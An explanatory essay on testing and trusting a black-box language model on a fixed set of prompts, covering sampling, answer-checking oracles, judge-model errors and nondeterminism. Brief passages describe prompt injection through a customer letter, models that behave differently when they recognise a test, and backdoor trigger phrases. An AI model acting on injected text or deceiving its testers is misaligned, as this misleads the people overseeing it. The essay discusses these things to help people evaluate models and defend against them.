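# Relying on a black-box language model over a finite set of prompts

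## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and produces more text. Companies and public bodies use such models to answer questions, write code, summarise documents and sort correspondence. Most of these organisations do not know how a model arrives at its answers, and its developers often cannot explain a particular answer either. People who study a model only through its inputs and outputs treat it as a black box.

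Someone who builds a system on a language model needs the model to be right only on the prompts the system will send. A prompt is the whole string that the model receives, including fixed instructions, earlier turns of a conversation and any inserted documents. How far can the builder rely on the model for those prompts, and what evidence would justify that? The answer depends largely on which prompts they are and whether anyone can write them down in advance.

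Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort letters from its customers. A program pastes each letter below a fixed instruction to put it into one of 12 categories, such as cancellation, complaint or change of address. The program then forwards the letter to the department that handles the category the model chose. Forty standard letters have wording that never changes, so each produces exactly the same prompt every time it comes in. The insurer also receives two million free-text letters a year, and nobody knows their wording until they arrive.

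The insurer is invented, but the job is ordinary. *Text Data Analysis and Classification Methods* (2026) describes machine-learning classifiers that sort real letters to a life insurer, pick out the cancellations and then analyse the reasons customers give. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). It found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though mostly still at the proof-of-concept stage.

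### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build the vocabulary, repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most frequent pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, and the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. On a large body of internet text, the same procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens or more, in which most common words are a single token.

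Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To get an answer, a program picks one token on the basis of those probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer sequence, and carries on until a special end token comes up. If the program draws each token at random according to its probability, the probability of a whole answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, to a prompt $x$ is a product:

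$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the answer tokens before it. Suppose the label "Change of address" takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, and the end token is then practically certain. The product is 0.87. Roughly one time in eight the same letter gets some other answer, although nothing about the letter, the instruction or the model has changed. (Strictly, the same characters can come from more than one sequence of tokens, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out, and the probability of a written label is the sum over all of them.)

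Drawing tokens at random in this way is sampling. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, adjusts how random it is. The model first gives each token $k$ a score $z_k$, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

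Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but its output is not necessarily the model's most probable answer. Suppose two of the insurer's labels are "Claim: motor" and "Claim: home", and for some letter the model gives "Claim" a probability of 0.55 as the first token and "Complaint" 0.45. If the probability after "Claim" splits evenly, each claim label has a probability of 0.275. "Complaint" is then the most probable label, but greedy decoding will never produce it because it picks "Claim" as the first token. Finding the most probable answer in general means comparing every possible sequence, which Baptista and colleagues describe as intractable because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. The insurer has only 12 labels to compare, and it can avoid the problem by choosing labels that begin with different tokens.

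Fixing the model version and decoding settings gives every prompt a definite probability distribution over answers. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines a language model this way, as a function from token sequences to distributions over whole strings. That function is the input-output map. For the insurer, each distribution reduces to 13 probabilities, one for each label and one for any other output. If a letter is a change of address and the map gives that label a probability of 0.87, the failure probability on that prompt is 0.13. The failure rate is the average of these failure probabilities over the prompts of a stated use.

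The insurer uses only the small part of the map where every prompt begins with its instruction. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, suggests thinking of the instruction as inducing a function of the inserted text alone, and distinguishes this function from the one the instruction's author intended. Even when the instruction looks clear to its author, the two functions can differ on some letters, and those letters are the insurer's failures.

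### What an assessor can see

How an assessor measures the 0.87 depends on their access to the model. With text only, they send the same letter many times and count the labels that come back. With next-token probabilities, they can multiply these together to get the figure from a single run. The deepest level of access includes the weights, which are the numbers set in training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes between prompt and output. With this access, an assessor can look for the causes of an answer as well as its frequency.

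Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define the levels of access slightly differently. Their black-box level provides only text, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Their grey-box level includes token probabilities and a limited view of activations, and their white-box level gives full access to the internals. For judging reliability, it helps to separate probabilities from activations, because a probability is still an output, and a test that uses it needs no theory of what happens inside the model. Developers have a reason to withhold even token probabilities, since Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

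Customers of the strongest models often get only text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove the temperature and token-probability settings unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the guide covers, does not offer that option, though some smaller models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. An insurer that chooses GPT-6 Astra can neither request greedy decoding nor read the 0.87 directly, so it has to estimate that probability by running the prompt repeatedly and counting the answers.

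Another reason to count is that these models can write out reasoning before they answer, and on Claude Fable 5.2 the customer cannot switch this off. The product formula then gives the probability of one particular piece of reasoning followed by the label. The probability of the label alone is the sum of these probabilities over every possible piece of reasoning, and there are far too many to add up. So even an assessor who has the weights would normally estimate the label's probability by sampling.

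### How many prompts there are

If the map were small enough, none of this would be much of a problem, since somebody could run every prompt and keep a record. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a couple of pages of text. Each position can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of possible prompts is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

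This number is finite, but it is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which physicists put at around $10^{80}$, and no computer will ever work through every prompt. A smaller vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would still give $10^{4{,}000}$ prompts. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each position, there would be $10^{1{,}000}$ sensible prompts. A limit of 1,000 tokens is also short by current standards, since Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2 a limit of a million.

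The same arithmetic applies to answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that a single prompt has as many possible answers as there are token sequences of the permitted length, so in general nobody can compute the exact chance of a harmful answer to even that one prompt.

By comparison, the insurer will send the model twenty million free-text letters over ten years, plus the same forty standard letters over and over. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so at 1,000 tokens a prompt, running the forty letters once costs 32 cents and running a year's free-text letters costs $16,000, excluding output charges. The insurer can afford both, but customers have not yet written next year's free-text letters, so a tester who wants to know today how the model will handle them has to reason from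 other letters.

### Three claims about the answers

"We tested it and it works" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be very weak evidence for another.

The insurer might mean that the model answers correctly on every prompt in a written list, here the forty standard letters. A single wrong answer refutes this claim, but one correct answer to each letter does not quite establish it, because the model's answers are sampled and can differ from one run to the next. A letter with a failure probability of 0.13, for example, passes a single test 87 times in 100. The tester has all forty prompts and can run each as often as they like, but the results apply only to those exact prompts.

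The insurer might instead mean that the model rarely fails on prompts from a described source, such as next year's free-text post. This is a claim about expected use, and nobody can test it until the insurer gives a number. Suppose it claims a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, which would still allow 2,000 misfiled letters a year. One misfiled letter would not refute the claim, but too many in a representative sample would. If a tester draws 1,000 letters at random from the post and finds ten misfiled, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce ten or more errors in only about one in ten million such samples.

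The claim includes a description of the source of the prompts, which software testers call its operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, because users differ in how often they send the inputs on which it fails. Two insurers could run the same model with the same instruction and see quite different failure rates if one's customers mostly write to change an address and the other's mostly write about disputed claims. Zhao therefore concludes that a score on a benchmark (a public test set on which developers compare models) summarises behaviour on selected tasks, and bears on future service only if someone can connect those tasks to the intended use.

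The most ambitious reading is that the model answers acceptably whatever string it receives, which is a claim about any prompt. The standard is "acceptably" rather than "correctly" because a page of random characters has no correct category, and the best one can ask for is a harmless answer. A single string that gets an unacceptable answer refutes the claim, even if the string is contrived and a customer is unlikely to send it by accident. Some people will send such strings on purpose. Schlangen discusses prompt injection, in which the inserted text contains words that the model may treat as part of its instruction or as a replacement for it. For example, a letter could include a line telling the model to file it as a cancellation regardless of what else it contains. Testing can find such strings, but any realistic number of tests covers a negligible fraction of the $10^{5{,}000}$ possibilities,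 so support for a claim about any prompt has to come from something other than the number of tests passed.

The claim about expected use does not imply the claim about the list. If one of the forty standard letters comes in twice a year and the model gets it wrong every time, the failure rate over all the post barely changes, but those two errors may still matter, depending on the letter.

### Partly understood, yet controlled

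An insurer can, in a limited sense, understand and control a model without access to its weights or activations. It understands the model in that it knows the input-output map on a limited set of inputs. It has measured what the model does with the forty letters, and perhaps estimated how often it fails on the rest, but it doesn't know why the map has those values (philosophers disagree about how much that gap matters). It controls the model by deciding which inputs reach it and what happens to the answers. The insurer's program can refuse to send anything except a letter under the fixed instruction, hand a clerk any answer that is not one of the 12 labels, and keep a letter marked "Cancellation" from ending a policy until a person has read it. Both the understanding and the control depend on the instruction and the model staying the same. If a colleague rewords the instruction, the forty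 letters produce forty new prompts, and if the supplier replaces the model, the old measurements describe a map that the insurer no longer uses.

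## Deciding whether an answer is correct

To count ten misfiled letters in a sample of 1,000, the insurer's tester needs a procedure that compares each label with the right one. This procedure is called the oracle, and every failure rate depends on it. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred, because an oracle can miss failures and flag acceptable answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) defines an oracle as a function that reads a complete answer and returns yes or no. Its software computes proven bounds on the chance that a model's answer passes, but these hold only for the chosen function. If the function searches for banned words, the bounds apply to the use of those words, not to harm in general.

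### Kinds of oracle

The strictest oracle accepts only an exact match with a stored answer. It suits the insurer's sorting job, where there are only 12 permitted labels, but works badly when the same answer can be written in several ways. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct mathematical answers that rule-based checkers can reject, including one that differs from the stored answer only in having ∞ instead of +∞. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a physics grader that gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the stored answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. Looser rules accept such answers but can also accept wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared several graders and found that the strictest script rejected answers because of punctuation, while OpenAI's o3 model gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly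 correct.

A program can also test what an answer does. In most coding benchmarks, the model writes code and the benchmark runs tests on it. The tests may require details that the task never mentioned, or fail to exercise the feature at all. In February 2026, OpenAI gave up one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated review judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected working code, and others passed incomplete fixes.

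Mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean, whose core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, the kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the intended problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found benchmark problems whose formal versions were easier than the originals, for instance because they covered only non-negative numbers. A model that proves the easier version still gets full credit.

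Translation can also hide a wrong answer. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proof steps into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system fixed it because the Lean statement would not otherwise compile. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction, and it is a bad fault in an oracle because it lets wrong answers pass.

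Experts can judge answers that no program can check, such as medical advice, but they cost more and sometimes make mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, compared their corrections of 100 mathematics questions with another team's. The teams differed on one question, where an expert on the other team had accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one.

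A judging model is a language model that grades another model's answers according to written instructions. Evaluators often use one to grade free text when exact match fails and experts are too expensive. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts the early result that made the practice popular, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Getting the same verdict from a judge twice is therefore not evidence that the verdict is right.

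### Errors in the answer key

Exact match works only if the stored answers are right, and many in public benchmarks are not. *Jais 3* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten standard test sets. It also notes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, revised 28 of its 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1. Answer keys generated by programs can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found a tax benchmark whose answer-key program did not implement an instruction to keep one line of the form from falling below zero. Applying that rule changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

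Vendrow and colleagues built "platinum" benchmarks, meant to be clean enough that a reliable model could score 100%. They gave questions from 15 popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Where they found a fault, they corrected the key or removed the question. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, they removed 27 of 300 questions and relabelled three, and the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, another set of school problems, it fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures were real. The last few percent of errors on such benchmarks therefore included real model failures, though people had attributed them to mistakes in the key.

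On harder questions, faults in the benchmark or the grader can account for nearly all of a model's apparent errors. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

Both audits focused on answers marked wrong. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody reviews the question, so Vendrow and colleagues call their count of errors a lower bound. The insurer's smaller test set can also contain wrong labels. If clerks mislabel 3% of the letters, a perfect model will appear to fail on 3% of them, and the test cannot support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

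### Correcting a measured failure rate

Let $p$ be the true failure rate. An oracle's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. The observed failure rate $r$ is then

$$r = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose the insurer has a judging model check 100,000 filed letters. The true failure rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 1%.

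| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misfiled | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correctly filed | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The observed failure rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and only 90 of the 1,089 flagged letters, about 8%, are real failures. The judge is correct on 99% of the letters, but correctly filed letters are so common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false flags than there are real failures.

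If the insurer knows $s$ and $f$, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judging models, estimating the two error rates from a calibration set that people have also labelled. (They measure accuracy instead of failure, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.)

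With the figures above, the formula gives (1.089 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.1%, as it should. But if the insurer had estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the result would have been 0.21%, and an estimate of 1.1% would have given a result slightly below zero. When $p$ is small, $r$ and $f$ are nearly equal, so a slight error in $f$ can be as large as the difference between them.

Measuring $f$ precisely enough takes a great many human labels. If the judge has graded so many letters that chance variation in $r$ is negligible, and $p$ is small, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues reduces to roughly

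$$\text{standard error of } p \approx \frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of correctly filed letters that people have labelled. With 1,000 of them, the 95% margin is about ±0.7 percentage points, seven times the rate the insurer wants to measure. With 40,000 it is still ±0.11 points. If people instead labelled 40,000 randomly chosen letters and ignored the judge altogether, they would expect to find 40 failures, with a margin of about ±0.03 points. So for rare failures the correction can be worse than simply counting by hand. Lee and colleagues find that a judge saves the most labour when about half the answers are correct, which is a long way from the insurer's case.

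Correcting for a judge's errors can produce impossible results when the calibration set is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended titles missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and the correction gave three of four models a rate below zero.

### Judging models compared with people

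Evaluators usually report how often a judge agrees with people, but $s$ and $f$ matter more. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate both for a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. Both rejected 27.1% as incorrect, the judge alone rejected another 10.8%, and the human raters alone rejected 0.9%. The sensitivity $s$ was 27.1/28.0, or 97%, and the false-alarm rate $f$ was 10.8/72.0, or 15%. Overall, the judge rejected 38% of the answers and the human raters rejected 28%. If a better model failed on 1% of the questions and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would reject about 16% of that model's answers.

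A judge can also agree with human labels on most responses while missing every error. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a judge against labels by the paper's authors on 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge called every response a faithful description, so it agreed with the authors on 102 and missed all three inaccuracies they had found. Three cases are too few to estimate sensitivity well, but a judge that never flags anything has $s = f = 0$, which makes the correction formula divide by zero.

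Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four models' verdicts with human labels on whether answers respected human rights. Under one set of instructions, Fanar missed violations about 14 times as often as it raised false alarms. When the instructions included examples, it did so about five times as often. ChatGPT's false alarms outnumbered its missed violations. Error rates therefore need to be measured separately for each combination of judge and instructions.

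Sometimes a judge detects faults but the final pass/fail result doesn't reflect them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its judge could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, half of which fitted none of these categories. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and scored 113 of them under brand voice. The automatic pass/fail check ignored all the scores and failed none of the 220 conversations, so no formula can recover the failure rate from its results.

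Results are better when the judge has a narrow question and something definite to compare the answer with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported security flaws matched documented ones. Two doctoral students labelled 50 randomly chosen reports without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48.

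Correctness is harder to judge in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems to real clinical questions, and three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, the average correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers. These figures are coarse because four systems form only six pairs. OpenEvidence, the company behind the winning system, ran the survey, but the physicians did not know which system had written which answer.

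### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade one another on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Suppose a customer asks the insurer to "stop the direct debit", wanting only to pay by card in future, and the model files the letter as a cancellation. A judge that interprets the phrase the same way will accept that classification.

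Adding judges helps less when they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was only as informative as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. Zhao points out that agreement among judges cannot by itself reveal a bias they all share. Detecting such a bias requires cases whose correct answers are known from another source.

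Because of shared mistakes, $s$ and $f$ can also change with the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The difference $s-f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In the same study, using one model's calibration to correct both models' scores could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. An insurer that changes its supplier should therefore recalibrate its judge on the new model's answers.

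### Disputed answers and degrees of failure

Some prompts have no agreed answer. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians who compared the same pair of answers agreed with each other only 74–77% of the time. A letter that reads "You ignored my complaint, so cancel my policy" could reasonably go to either of two departments. Vendrow and colleagues removed such questions from benchmarks, but the insurer will still receive such letters. It can accept either label, or write a rule that cancellations take priority. If it does neither, it should report the disputed letters separately, because counting them all as failures or all as successes could change the failure rate by more than the one in 1,000 it is trying to establish.

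Failures also differ in severity. Sending a change of address to the complaints department delays it by a day, while treating a complaint as a cancellation could leave somebody without cover. Zhao suggests setting a limit for failures above a stated severity, and gives the example of a billing service that must show that its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The insurer could allow one misfiled letter in 1,000 overall, but only one in 100,000 misfiled in a way that might wrongly end a policy. It would need to know the oracle's error rates on serious failures separately, since an oracle that detects trivial mistakes may still miss serious ones.

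### Double labelling and random audits

Two clerks who label the same letters independently catch many of each other's mistakes. If each mislabels 2% of letters and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.04%, and a third person can settle the letters on which they differ. If both clerks have misunderstood the same rule, they will agree on the wrong label, so it helps if the third person also reviews some of the letters on which they agreed.

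Labellers should decide whether an answer is correct before they see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls labellers towards the judge. OpenAI had five engineers review each coding task that its first filter had flagged, and had them form their own views before they read the automated analysis.

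When failures are rare, people's time is best spent checking every flagged answer and a random sample of the passed ones. In the example above, clerks would check all 1,089 flagged letters and confirm 90 failures, which removes the false alarms without having to estimate $f$. They would then check a random sample of, say, 3,000 of the 98,911 letters the judge passed. If they found no failures, the insurer could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 99 of the passed letters (0.1%) were misfiled. That would put the failure rate for the whole batch between 0.09% and 0.19% after 4,089 human checks, provided the clerks' verdicts are right.

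## Checking every prompt on a fixed list

The insurer's forty standard letters are the easiest case because a tester can write out every prompt in full and check each answer, without having to guess how the model will treat other letters. Zhao notes that a fault in a frozen, deterministic program recurs whenever the program receives the same input in the same state. If the insurer's system were frozen and deterministic, one correct answer to each letter would be enough.

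The insurer first freezes the model version, the instruction, the decoding settings and the software that assembles the prompts. It then captures the forty prompts as they leave that software, because the text a clerk sees on screen may lack headers or spaces that the model receives. The tester runs each prompt, two clerks label the letters independently, and a log records the prompt, the answer, the verdict, the settings and the date. The log should also hold a hash of each prompt, a short code that depends on every character. In use, the program computes the hash of each outgoing prompt and looks it up in the log. If the hash is missing, nobody has checked that prompt, even if it closely resembles one of the forty.

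### What has to stay the same

For the result to carry over into use, all of these have to match:

- the full sequence of tokens, including any text the supplier adds out of the customer's sight
- the model's weights and the precision of the numbers it calculates with
- the decoding settings and, if the program samples, the random seed (the number that determines its random choices)
- the serving software, the hardware and the order in which they do the arithmetic
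- the rule that turns the output into a label, and the correct label itself

Changing only the seed may change the model's answer, but not the probability of each possible answer. The correct label can also change, which is easy to forget. If the insurer merges two departments, an answer that the log marks as correct can become wrong even though the model behaves as it did before.

OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that a single extra space, newline or hidden character in the prompt can change the output. Dates are a common cause of such changes. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the prompt. When their test runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts got different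 answers on different chips, though none would have with the date fixed. A customer's name, or a retrieved document that somebody has edited since the test, also changes the prompt.

The supplier can also change the model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of token probabilities at 189 endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models whose weights anyone can download. Two suppliers declined to give details, but one of them said it makes changes regularly. The effects can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023.

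Some suppliers give customers a way to spot changes. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each answer that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration. A changed fingerprint is a reason to repeat the check, but Microsoft says answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint stay the same. The insurer can also rerun its forty letters every morning, which costs about $117 a year, excluding output charges. This would catch a change that reliably alters one of the forty labels.

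Defaults and fallbacks need recording too. According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't specify a reasoning effort runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2. Customers can also choose to have a request retried automatically on an older model if Claude Fable 5.2 declines it. If the insurer turns this on, a letter could get its label from a model that nobody tested.

### Different answers to the same prompt

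Even with the prompt, weights and settings fixed, greedy decoding can give different answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

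A model computes its token scores from very many such sums. The differences are usually too small to matter, but greedy decoding always picks the top token, even when the next one scores almost as high. The model computes each token from the text before it, so one changed token can change all the later ones. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

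A customer's answer can change because of how many other people are using the service. A server handles several customers' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip divides up its sums. The busier the server is, the larger the batch tends to be. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that a popular explanation was mostly wrong. That explanation blamed the unpredictable order in which the chip's many processors finish their work, but the operations that a model uses to produce an answer generally give identical results when they run again on identical inputs.

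Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the model's chip-level routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

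Changing the hardware can also change the order in which numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models in 12 setups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same in all 12. Higher precision makes a changed token unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. These layers then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips.

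Caching is another cause. To save time, a server often stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. It could do this for the insurer's prompts, which all begin with the same instruction. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested caching with requests sent one at a time, which rules out batch effects. With reuse off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. With reuse on, a small Qwen model's output differed from its output without reuse in 37.4% of multi-step tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the weights had been compressed to four bits.

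In the same study, caching corrected some answers to school mathematics problems and made others wrong, with no detectable net change in accuracy. Such changes matter a great deal for a claim about a list, because a letter that passed the test can fail in use, but they might not matter for a claim about expected use, because the failure rate stays about the same.

People who run a model on their own servers can now get repeatable answers if they accept slower generation. The widely used serving program vLLM has an option for batch invariance. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the option beta and lists the models it has been tested on. With a fixed seed, even sampled answers repeat. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when one request that needed determinism was added to a batch of ten that didn't, because every request then had to use the slower kernels. It instead proposes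 generating answers at normal speed and checking them against a deterministic rerun. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and pads the batches, because a token usually gets the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape.

Customers of hosted models have fewer options. *PerfArena* (2026), a comparison of models' code, requested temperature zero wherever the supplier accepted it, but only grok-4.6 and glm-5.3-flash ran that way. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* confirms that the service ignores the setting. One run per letter is therefore not enough for most leading models.

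If the insurer runs its own model, it should record how far ahead the winning label was. Rounding is unlikely to change a label that leads by 97% to 1%, but it may well change one that leads by 48% to 46%. Written reasoning adds many more places where a token can change, though differently worded reasoning can still end in the same label.

### Why a test cannot look different from use

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A fixed list removes this problem. The model keeps no memory from one request to the next unless some software puts it into the prompt, so everything it has to go on is in the string $x$. If the test prompt and the live prompt are identical, and the model and settings are too, then for every answer $y$

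$$P(y \mid x, \text{test}) = P(y \mid x, \text{use})$$

Something in $x$ may lead the model to treat the letter as a test, but it will do so just as often when a customer sends the same letter. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works internally, and it applies even to a model deliberately trained to deceive testers. If a secret phrase triggers bad behaviour, either one of the forty prompts contains the phrase and testing that prompt triggers the behaviour too, or none of them does and the phrase cannot affect the model's responses to them.

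Even with equal probabilities, a few test runs can miss a rare failure. The strings must also be identical, so a test letter with the policy number TEST-0001 doesn't count. Rounding depends on the state of the server, which is not part of the string. If the insurer tests on a quiet server at night but its post arrives on busy mornings, the arithmetic may differ systematically. The insurer can avoid this by testing on the live service at normal hours, or by using batch-invariant kernels with cache reuse off.

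### When answers become part of the next prompt

The argument covers only the first step of a longer job. Suppose the insurer has the model summarise each letter and then choose a label based on both the letter and the summary. The second prompt contains text that the model wrote, so a differently worded summary produces a prompt that nobody has tested. If each step has just three possible outputs, ten steps can produce $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ histories from one letter. Ten steps is realistic because the tasks in *Same Request, Different Answer* took about ten requests on average, and each request included the whole conversation so far.

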